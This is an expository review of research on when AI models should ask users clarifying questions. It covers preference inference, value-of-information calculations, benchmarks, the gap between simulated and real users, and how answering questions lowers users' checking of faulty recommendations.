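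Comparisons didn't produce more agreement between people than ratings did. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a weighted kappa of .48 for ratings and .43 for comparisons, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two formats also gave somewhat different results for the same person. The preference calculated from a person's ratings matched their direct choice in 60% of cases, counting "neither" as a third possible answer. Kappa between the formats was .50 for the preferred response and .54 when it included the size of the difference.

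Only about a quarter of the items on which people strongly disagreed in one format also produced strong disagreement in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. That is plausible, given how often people choose one option but put a higher price on another. But nobody in this study used the same format twice, so some of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency that would also have appeared if people had repeated either format.

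A rating can show that both responses are poor, which a comparison can't, but it hides small differences because two responses can both get a 4. An assistant choosing between two hotels should ask the user to compare them, and one checking whether its finished itinerary is good enough should ask the user to rate it. If it asks how much better one option is, it should take the size of the difference into account. Lambert notes that some developers collected degrees of preference and then reduced them to a win or loss for training, so "slightly better" counted as much as "far better".

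### Adding the request and past behaviour

A tap is rarely the only evidence. Multiplying odds is a convenient way to combine several pieces, where the odds of an intent are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. For each piece of evidence, the assistant multiplies the odds of "quiet" by

P(evidence, if the user wants quiet) / P(evidence, if the user wants central).

The odds that the family wants a quiet hotel start at 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. The tap multiplies them by 1 / 0.3, which gives odds of 2.2 and a probability of 0.69, as before. Suppose the original request mentioned a child who sleeps badly, and that families who want quiet are three times as likely to mention this as families who don't. The odds rise to 6.7. If the family also chose a quiet hotel last year, and people who want one now are 1.5 times as likely to have done so as people who don't, the odds reach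 10 and the probability 0.91.

Multiplication is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something that the others don't. If the 40% already came from families who mention children who sleep badly, multiplying counts the request twice. Last year's booking adds very little if the family just accepted the assistant's recommendation. If the user wrote "it has to be quiet" but then taps "central", the assistant should point out the conflict instead of relying on the arithmetic, because the user probably made a mistake in one of the two or changed plans.

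*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system along these lines for choosing investments. Each type of question has its own response model, with a version of Bradley-Terry for comparisons. A language model converts free text, including the user's opening message, into a limited adjustment of the same estimates. The prior comes from a survey of investors. In tests on five simulated investors, the researchers measured how far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best available one, judged by each investor's hidden preferences. After one question, the new system's average shortfall was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five questions, its own shortfall had fallen to 0.038.

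A version that used the same survey data and the same method of finding out what mattered to the investor, but then asked only comparison questions, started at 0.279, so the variety of questions didn't produce the early lead. For some investors, the full system's recommendations got worse again in later rounds, while the simpler version's kept improving.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that much of the benefit comes from knowing other people's preferences. Its system learns which preferences tend to go together, such as that people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response based on everything the user wants, the system scored 77 to 87 after five questions, depending on the subject. Using the average person's preferences without asking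 any questions scored 72 to 82.

The average preference can still be wrong for a large minority of users. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes would choose a response with a table over the same response without one 54% of the time, but that 42% of users prefer no table. A prior based on other people should therefore be weak enough for one clear answer from the user to overrule it.

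Language models can also learn to make this kind of inference. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined small models that, in each of five rounds, recommend one of three flights and then see which one a simulated traveller chose. One model was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another on the travellers' true choices. The first matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. The ideal assistant sometimes guessed wrong about the traveller, but its guesses reflected what anyone could reasonably conclude from the evidence so far. Making one of the traveller's five choices random did not significantly affect either model's accuracy, but making three random reduced both.

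Bayes' rule is harder to apply when nobody can list the possible intents in advance. *BED-LLM* (2025) deals with this by treating an intent as a paragraph about someone's taste in films, and it produced better recommendations than simply prompting a model to ask questions. Its 200 users were simulated too. Experiments with simulated users can show whether the arithmetic works, but not whether the response models fit real people, because the designers decide how the users answer. Bose and colleagues say they didn't test noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences.

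### When a stored preference should lapse

An assistant that ended last year's booking 91% sure that the family wanted quiet shouldn't start this year's at 91%. If *k* is the probability that the old preference still applies, a simple estimate is

P(quiet now) = k × P(quiet then) + (1 − k) × P(quiet for a new family).

With *k* at 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.65. As *k* falls towards zero, the stored preference stops affecting the estimate, and the assistant treats the family like any other. Reducing the preference's weight gradually is better than deleting it on a fixed date, because an old preference can still be a useful hint.

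How quickly *k* should fall depends more on what has changed than on how much time has passed. Bose and colleagues treat preferences as specific to a task, since the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. Similarly, a parent who wanted quiet on a family holiday may want to be near the conference centre on a work trip the following week. If the assistant stored the reason for the first preference ("son wakes at night"), it can infer that the reason doesn't apply when the parent travels alone, which it couldn't infer from just the preference and its date.

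When a user's new answer contradicts an old one, the assistant should usually follow the new one for the current task. It needn't erase the old answer after a single tap, though, because the tap may be a slip or reflect a passing mood. But if a user has stated a need, such as using a wheelchair or having a nut allergy, the assistant should remember it until the user corrects it. The assistant should also confirm the need when it affects a booking, since asking once too often is much less serious than forgetting.

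A developer can estimate *k* by occasionally showing users a saved preference and asking whether it still holds. To limit acquiescence, the question should offer the old choice next to a real alternative.

### Carelessness or preference

The calculation depends on knowing that 30% of users choose the first option without reading the list. The assistant can't learn that number from the family's answer, or even from a thousand answers to the same question. In the example, 58% of users choose "quiet", but the same share would choose it if everyone read the list and 58% wanted quiet.

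A developer needs other data to separate users who want "quiet" from users who just take the top option, and the easiest way to get it is to vary the order across users. In the example, 58% would choose "quiet" when it comes first and 28% when it comes second. The 30-point difference is the share who take the top option. The other 70% are attentive, and the 28% are the attentive users who want quiet, so the true share is 0.28 / 0.7, or 40%.

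This reveals only carelessness that favours a position, so it misses users who tap at random or follow some other shortcut. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates a position effect of 0.02 when people choose between chatbot responses, which in the Bradley-Terry formula would turn an even chance into 50.5%. Yet when two responses are otherwise similar, a user with average tastes picks one with a perfect accuracy score over one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. Such users may not be reading closely, may not notice the errors, or may care more about something else, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Even loading speed might matter, since *compar:IA* warns that people may find faster responses more reliable regardless of their content.

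Until better data are available, the assistant can try several lapse rates and see whether the decision changes. If 2% of users pick the first option without reading, "quiet" has a probability of 0.97. If 60% do, it has a probability of 0.53. The assistant can go ahead if it would book the quiet hotel at either probability, but if it would book only at 0.97, it has a reason to find out more.

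## Deciding whether and what to ask

Answering a question takes the user's time, so the assistant has to judge whether another one is worth asking. Suppose the family loses 10 units if the assistant books the wrong hotel and nothing if it books the right one. The units are arbitrary, but the trouble of answering a question must be measured in the same ones. As before, 40% of similar families want a quiet hotel and 60% want a central one. Without asking, the assistant should book the central hotel, which will be wrong 40% of the time, for an average loss of 4 units. A perfectly reliable answer would reduce that loss to zero, so the question would be worth 4 units.

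If "quiet" again comes first on the list and 30% of users pick the first option without reading it, 18% of families will want a central hotel but tap "quiet" and end up in the wrong place. The average loss is 1.8, which reduces the value of the question from 4 to 2.2. An assistant that believes every answer would still value the question at 4. If the effort of answering amounted to 3 on the same scale, that assistant would ask when it should have booked without asking.

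The general rule is to ask when

expected loss if acting now − expected loss if acting after the answer > cost of asking.

Decision theorists call the left-hand side the *value of information*, and they worked out the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. The response model from the previous section enters through the second term, because the loss after an answer depends on how often answers are wrong. The order of the options matters too:

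| Users who take the first option unread | Worth of the question, "quiet" first | Worth of the question, "central" first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The question is more useful with "central" listed first, because a careless tap then leads the assistant to do what it would have done anyway. With "quiet" first, a careless tap can make it abandon a sensible guess. If two-thirds of users tapped the first option without reading, a tap on "quiet" with this order would leave the odds exactly even, and the question would be useless. If the only goal is to book the right hotel, the assistant should therefore list the likelier option first, but a developer who wants to measure carelessness still has to vary the order.

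The cost of asking is harder to pin down. In the interview experiments, a minute of explanation bought about seven points of accuracy on complicated questions, which would be worth 0.7 here. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats short messages as free and charges for words beyond a set budget. Most parents would presumably spend three seconds to avoid a ruined weekend. But if the family can cancel free of charge and would notice the mistake in time, a wrong booking might cost 1 instead of 10. The same question is then worth 0.22, and the assistant may as well book. (Being asked can also change how closely people check the result, which this calculation leaves out.)

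### Choosing the question

A question has no value unless some answer to it would change what happens next. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that an answer can't have a positive information value if it leaves the assistant's beliefs, its authorisation and the value of every later action unchanged. Authorisation matters because an assistant can be certain which hotel the family wants and still need permission to spend $900.

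Being unsure is a poor reason to ask. Suppose half of all families prefer a sweet breakfast, but both hotels serve sweet and savoury. Suppose also that one family in twenty needs step-free access. Booking an ordinary room for them is a loss of 100, because they can't get into it, while booking the more expensive accessible room for a family that doesn't need it is a loss of 6. The table measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The last column assumes that 30% of users don't read the question and pick "quiet" or leave the box for step-free access empty.

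| Question | Uncertainty | Worth with reliable answers | Worth with careless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet or savoury breakfast? | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet or central? | 0.97 bits | 4 | 2.2 |
| Does anyone need step-free access? | 0.29 bits | 5 | 3.5 |

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask a question. An assistant usually doesn't know what the user ate for breakfast, but the answer rarely affects the help it gives. The most valuable question may be one whose answer the assistant could guess correctly 95% of the time, if a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

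Programming agents can check whether an answer would matter. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that writes a program for each possible answer to a question, runs the programs, and keeps the question only if they behave differently. An earlier system also looked for differences between programs, but it asked many unnecessary questions. On a benchmark of clarifying questions for code, the new method had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones, with agents built on four models. A travel assistant could do something similar by searching for hotels under each answer and dropping the question if the same hotel ranked first every time.

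The user also has to be able to answer the question. A parent can say whether their son wakes at night, but probably not whether the hotel's windows have double glazing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines 700 software tasks with missing details and separates the questions a simulated user could answer from those it couldn't. It also warns that extra questions can fill the conversation with irrelevant material, which offsets what the agent learns.

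Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model supply the numbers for this kind of calculation. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, proposes some questions and predicts the answers. The program then subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence was high enough, both of which the researchers had tuned for each task.

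The method did less well when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a test that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked anything scored 0. The method evidently overestimated how much it would learn from asking, possibly because the model's probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. It also relies on the model's predictions of how a user would reply, and nothing in it makes the model allow for people who don't read the options. That omission matters most for closed questions, which are the only kind the method asks, to keep the arithmetic manageable.

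### Asking, assuming or showing a draft

The assistant may also be able to resolve its uncertainty by looking the answer up, for example in last year's bookings. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one busy person. An agent that searches for itself leaves that person free to help the others, but each failed search makes the next one a little less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask. It can do other work while it waits for the reply.

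The assistant could instead state an assumption, such as "I'll book the central hotel at six unless you'd rather have somewhere quiet." The 60% who want a central hotel then don't have to do anything. If 70% of the others read the message and object, the average loss is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, the same as for the question with "central" first. If only 30% object, the loss is 2.8, and the question is better unless the burden of answering it exceeds that of reading the message by at least 1.6. The better choice therefore depends on how many people read a message that doesn't require a reply. The evidence on defaults suggests that fewer people read such a message than read a question, because a question at least makes them stop.

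A draft is useful when people can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. A parent who sees an itinerary with a map may notice that the hotel is on a four-lane road, which the assistant had not asked about. But a draft takes longer to read than a question, and some users will accept it for the same reasons they leave a pre-ticked box ticked. It works best when the assistant can produce it with little effort and nothing irreversible happens before the user has seen it.

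A study of research agents, which search the web and write long reports, provides some evidence on assumptions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent and then reworded because the answer missed the point. The first versions mostly lacked technical terms, the kind of answer wanted, or limits such as a place or period. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents.

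With all of these details missing, scores fell by 26% to 65%. An agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents asked in 2% or fewer. In most cases, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The reports still cited their sources about as accurately as before, so a user would have had little warning. One question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the report was mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score halved.

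Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of the four conditions, agents that stated one lost more points than agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is bad, which would make those cases harder from the start. A more basic reason not to treat this as evidence against stating assumptions is that a stated assumption helps because the user can correct it, and this experiment had no user to do so.

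### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Researchers were studying clarifying questions before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Rao and Daumé ranked clarifying questions by the expected value of the answers, and in 2019 a dataset called Qulac let researchers test which questions a search engine should ask about a vague query. Early studies of chatbots found that the chatbots rarely asked clarifying questions unless prompted to. By 2023, researchers were also prompting language models to learn people's preferences by asking questions, though Dong and colleagues say that prompting alone often produces a poor strategy.

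Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026) tested whether models fail to ask clarifying questions because they don't notice ambiguity. The study used 1,000 questions from a standard dataset. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Ten models first answered the questions as they normally would, then separately judged whether each question was ambiguous.

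Most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When the task was to respond to the questions instead, they answered more than 95% of the time in most conditions. Even the models that asked for clarification most often, from the Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less. Su and Cardie think training is responsible, because people reward responses that look helpful, but they didn't test this.

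The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition came from overusing that label. GPT-4 underused it and recognized at most 27% of the ambiguous questions. Answering can also be the right choice. Someone who asks who played Annie can read a list of three actresses with little effort, and answering a question about which film they meant would take more. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants.

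### Training a model to ask

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, developed a benchmark called AskBench to measure this behaviour and a training method to improve it. They took questions from four tests of mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning, and had a language model remove details that the answer depended on. A question about a 65-year-old diabetic with sudden chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. The missing details were listed for each question. A second set of questions kept the details but added a confident false claim, which the model being tested had to correct. Each set had 400 questions.

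A separate model, the judge, runs each conversation. If the tested model asks a question, the judge plays the user and reveals only what the model asked for. If the tested model answers, the judge grades it. The tested model has three turns and must answer by the last.

The same kind of list guides the training. On every turn before the last, the model gains or loses points as follows:

- −2 for answering already
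- −0.8 for a question that covers nothing on the list
- +0.8 for a question that covers some of the missing details
- +1 for a question that covers all of them

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward scheme that, on the last turn, gives it +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for still asking. The table shows results for questions with missing details. "All details obtained" is the share of answered cases in which the model obtained every missing detail before answering.

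| Model | Correct answers | All details obtained | Asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |

A small model overtook two much larger ones, which shows that asking is a skill developers can train. But Gemini got more than half of the answers right while rarely obtaining all the missing details, so it must often have answered correctly without them, by inference or luck. A model that asks about everything on the list therefore asks some questions that wouldn't have changed its answer.

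The scoring encourages this because it rewards a question for covering a missing detail, regardless of how much the detail matters, and never penalizes taking up the user's time. On another benchmark, which mixes vague and clear requests, the trained model asked about 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%. But it responded directly to only 62.5% of the clear ones, while the untrained model responded directly to all of them. A version trained on false claims asked about every vague request and half of the clear ones. Zhao and colleagues say developers can adjust this caution to suit how many questions users will tolerate. One way would be to include clear requests in the training and subtract points for every question.

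### Agents at work

Benchmarks for programming agents often start by making a clear task vague. The instructions for creating tasks in *ClarEval* (2026) include "Ensure the code cannot be written correctly without asking". Such tasks can show whether an agent is able to ask, but not whether it asks too much, because every task needs a question. *SWE-Clar* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. Its agent plays a freelancer who inspects the client's existing code before asking anything, keeps to one topic per message and suggests options where they help. The prompt also forbids a general questionnaire at the start.

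Records of real use suggest that agents seldom stop to ask. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 programming sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it slightly more often, and after about 46% of prompts they objected to what it had done. Anthropic had found instead that Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it. Their developers were early adopters working on public projects, which may account for some of the difference, and the two teams may also have counted requests for clarification differently.

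Asking questions at a rate of 3% isn't necessarily too low, since most turns may contain nothing worth asking about. Users interrupt or object after half of all prompts, which looks worse, but many of those objections are reports that the code failed, and asking the user a question would not have prevented those failures. Some developers may also prefer to treat the agent's code as a draft and correct it, and a bad draft in a programming project is usually easy to throw away.

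*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents should ask more. Nine current models attempted 74 tasks on websites, such as booking a stay or comparing products. A language model played people of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and left some things out. Average completion fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with these requests.

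In a follow-up, Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Completion of the reworded tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%, so the questions didn't help. This is partly because models ask about the wrong things. Only 24% of the 609 questions in the main experiment concerned something the user had left out. The main reason is that missing information caused few of the failures. Among the cases where a reworded request did worse than the original, only 17% lost points solely because of things the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user said but still got it wrong.

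This adds a condition to the hotel calculation, which assumed that the assistant books the right hotel once it knows which one that is. If it still gets the booking wrong half the time, even a perfect answer saves only about half as much. In another 11% of the weaker results, the agent correctly stopped because the user had asked to see a draft or review the work first, but the benchmark marked the task as incomplete.

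### Simulated users who always know the answer

Nearly all experiments on asking use a language model in place of the user, because testing with people is slow and expensive. The simulated user in AskBench sees the complete question and supplies exactly the detail the model asked for. It never misunderstands, never taps the first option just to close a window, and always has a definite answer. In the hotel example, using such a simulation would mean assuming that no users are careless, which makes asking worth 4. With 30% of users careless, asking is worth 2.2, so the simulation would make it look almost twice as useful as it is.

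Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how far simulated users differ from people. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people.

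The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than real people, and they often volunteered names, order numbers and dates at once, where a person might just say they needed help with a return. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained when something went wrong, while the models were more likely to politely try another approach. Telling a model to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more like theirs but made the overall match worse.

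Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Success rates varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so developers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

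Neither study measured the benefit of asking, and an inflated success rate doesn't show whether that benefit is overstated. A simulated user who volunteers everything at the start leaves little to ask about, which would make questions look less useful than they are. Simulated users can also invent requirements. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask about tasks whose instructions were already complete, success at carrying out actions fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user replied with requirements that weren't in the task. A question might also prompt real users to form a new preference, but the agent would then be right to follow it. Benchmarks like AskBench are the most likely to overestimate the benefit of asking, because they remove a vital detail and then guarantee a perfect answer.

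The people in Zhou and colleagues' study played customers from written instructions, so they too knew what they were supposed to want, and none of them had to live with the result. The comparison shows how people convey a wish that someone has given them, but it can't show what happens when a parent has never thought about which part of the city to stay in.

### A test with survey-type errors

Developers could make simulated users more realistic by adding the errors that survey researchers have measured. An ordinary program should introduce them, since models evidently don't behave like people just because a prompt asks them to. The program would know what each simulated family needs and then spoil some of the answers:

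- Some families have circumstances that don't fit the question, such as a child who stays one night, and answer according to their own reading of it.
- Some take the first option or leave a default unchanged.
- Some say yes to any summary the assistant offers, including a wrong one.
- Some have no preference between the hotels, and give whichever answer the wording suggests.

For the last group, either hotel should count as correct. The assistant should lose points for asking them a question, and again if it stores their answer as a lasting preference.

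Each family would go through the same booking four times, with an assistant that acts at once, one that asks, one that states an assumption and one that shows a draft. The score would be the loss from wrong bookings plus a penalty for the user's time. The developer should run the test at several rates of careless answers, from zero to 60%. A method that does best across the whole range is a safe choice. If asking does best only when fewer than one user in ten is careless, the developer needs to measure carelessness before relying on that method.

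Some of the runs should then use people. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving them a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and level of difficulty, to see whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. For questions about preferences, it would be better to recruit families planning real trips and decide at random whether the assistant asks them or acts on its best guess. No one would know the right hotel in advance, but a few days later the researchers could show each family the full details of both hotels and let them switch for free. If the families who answered a question switch as often as those who didn't, the question wasted their time.

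## How being asked changes what users do next

That test involves showing every family both hotels rather than counting complaints, because answering a question might make a family less likely to complain. A parent who has just told the assistant they want somewhere quiet may assume it has handled that, and check the booking less closely. The question would then change the user's behavior as well as inform the assistant. Survey researchers have studied such side effects for decades, though mostly over periods of weeks or months.

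### Questions that change behaviour

People who answer questions about something they might do, such as exercising, sometimes become slightly more likely to do it. Researchers call this the *question-behaviour effect*. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* gives two examples. Students who answered questions about their intention to exercise reported 12% more exercise two months later. In another study, questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

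Reviews that combine many studies find smaller effects. They measure an effect as the gap between people who answered questions and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an effect of 0.24, which would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 people and found an effect of 0.06, which would raise the share from 50% to a little over 52%.

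Even 0.06 may be too high, because Miles and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. The estimate was −0.02, effectively zero, in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. But it was still 0.07 in the trials that did best on a checklist of possible biases, so the effect may be real in some circumstances. Wood and colleagues examined four possible explanations for the effect and found little support for any of them. If an assistant mentions travel insurance in a question, that probably won't lead many more users to buy it.

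Answering questions can also change people's later answers. Survey researchers call this *panel conditioning* because they notice it in panels, groups of people who take repeated surveys. *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies* (Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff, 2020) combined 154 comparisons of experienced and new respondents on sensitive subjects such as drug use. The average differences were very small and not statistically significant, and they shrank as the gap between surveys grew. In about half of the comparisons, though, the experienced group had answered only once before. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence of conditioning in at least some questions of a major US survey.

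A randomised experiment in Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* found that extra surveys modestly changed people's answers. Over 11 months, 10,855 panel members received six extra surveys about news and media, and 1,000 received none. Afterwards, 50% of the first group said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of the second. Pew thinks the first group had become more honest, since people tend to exaggerate how well they keep up with public affairs, but some may just have been tired of the questions.

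According to NORC, a US survey organisation, experienced respondents may also recognise questions that open a further set of questions and answer "no" to avoid the extra ones. Similarly, if ticking "special requirements" has always brought up another form, a parent booking a room through an assistant may leave the box empty and not get the cot they need. A low-quality clarifying question may also make people engage less with better ones later in the session. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with a search engine that showed this risk.

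### What people check after answering

The experiment most relevant to assistants, reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examined the few minutes after users were asked a question. In it, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Each person worked through three of six scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner.

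Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. In the New York scenario, for example, the hotel had to cost less than $360 for the night, including compulsory fees but not tax, and the assistant could ask whether the participant preferred somewhere quieter or more central. The assistant asked about two of the three parts in each scenario, and its recommendation always followed the participant's answers.

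The researchers planted one fault in two of the three recommendations each person received. A participant who wanted quiet might be offered a hotel on a quiet side street for $339, plus a compulsory $45 fee. The recommendation stated both figures correctly, but the $384 total was over the limit. Participants could therefore find the fault by comparing the text with the requirements, which were on the screen beside the chat. They then either accepted the recommendation or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

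| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Average time evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
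| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | No |

After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, people who had answered questions spent 23% less time on the review than those who hadn't. They were also faster when the recommendation was correct, so the difference wasn't just due to the others spending time on faults they had found.

Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when the fault was in a part that a question had addressed, compared with 43% when it was in a part that no question had addressed. In the group that answered no questions, 39% accepted, which is close to 43%, so most of the extra acceptance involved subjects the assistant had asked about. People were also less likely to name a fault in the parts that questions had addressed (23% against 37%), a statistically significant difference.

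Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that they have settled the matter. In conversation, a question and an answer normally establish that two people understand each other well enough to continue. But an assistant can understand that a family wants quiet and still exceed their budget. This effect differs from approval fatigue, which builds up over many prompts, because two questions per task were enough to produce it.

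### Less scrutiny or a better fit

Part of the difference may come from taste rather than scrutiny. Without questions, the assistant chose between the two preferences at random, so someone who wanted a quiet hotel often got a central one. They might then ask for a change without having noticed that the hotel was too expensive. Requests based on taste accompanied 18% of faulty recommendations among users who weren't asked questions, compared with 9% to 13% among those who were. The same problem affects the part the assistant hadn't asked about, where it also chose the preference at random. Taste doesn't directly explain why people named fewer faults in the parts they had answered questions about, though people may also read a recommendation more quickly when it suits them.

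Some of the time saved could come from familiarity, because people who had just weighed a quiet location against a central one already knew what would be in the recommendation. The review time also excludes the time they spent answering, so they may have thought about the decision just as much overall.

The rise in acceptance of correct recommendations, from 61% to 76%, is probably a benefit, because these people got something closer to what they wanted and had less to change. Both groups also distinguished correct from faulty recommendations about equally well, with a gap in acceptance of 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By that standard, people who were asked questions judged no worse, but they were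 more likely to accept correct and faulty recommendations alike.

Whether this does harm depends on how many faults the questions prevent. Suppose an assistant makes 100 bookings without asking, 20 of them are faulty, and users accept 39% of the faulty ones. About 8 bad bookings go through. If users accept 52% after answering questions, the assistant has to reduce the faulty bookings to 15 to keep that number at 8. A round of questions therefore has to prevent more than a quarter of the faults before fewer bad bookings go through, and an assistant should account for this when deciding whether to ask. The experiment can't show whether questions prevent that many, because both groups received the same number of planted faults.

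The experiment was also artificial in ways that could have affected the results. Participants sent a prewritten request, the researchers had assembled the recommendations from prepared paragraphs, and no participant would live in the flat. People with their own money at stake might check more. On the other hand, the researchers told participants to compare each recommendation with the requirements, an instruction ordinary users wouldn't get. The planted faults were also comparatively easy to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

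### Trust, effort and satisfaction

Studies have reached different results on whether an assistant's questions increase trust. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between people who had answered questions and those who hadn't, although the first group felt less need to double-check. When asked directly, 81% of that group agreed that the questions had made them trust the final recommendation more, but people tend to agree with such statements. Zheng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which clarifying questions increased both trust and mental effort. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment mostly didn't find answering an effort, perhaps because they only had to choose between two options each time.

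In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks, and about half of them could edit its plan before it acted. Being able to edit the plan didn't change how much they trusted the agent or make them better at telling good plans from bad ones, and it made the work more demanding and frustrating. On the three tasks where the agent's plan was already perfect, editing lowered the plan's average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

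Questions can also lead to longer conversations. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health concerns with two chatbots, one of which asked for relevant details. People rated that chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, and their conversations with it averaged 4.51 turns instead of 3.69. The extra turns came largely from answering the chatbot's questions, so they don't necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues, who found less engagement. The study didn't measure whether people examined the advice or whether it was correct. Despite the better ratings, participants showed no clear preference for which chatbot to use in future.

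Satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of whether a question helped. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, average satisfaction was 5.3 out of 7 with questions and 4.9 without, even though people accepted more faulty recommendations when asked questions. Someone who hasn't noticed that a hotel is over budget has no reason to be dissatisfied before the bill arrives, and most ratings are given before then. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* cites a study of voice search in which clarification improved people's experience even when it didn't improve the system's performance.

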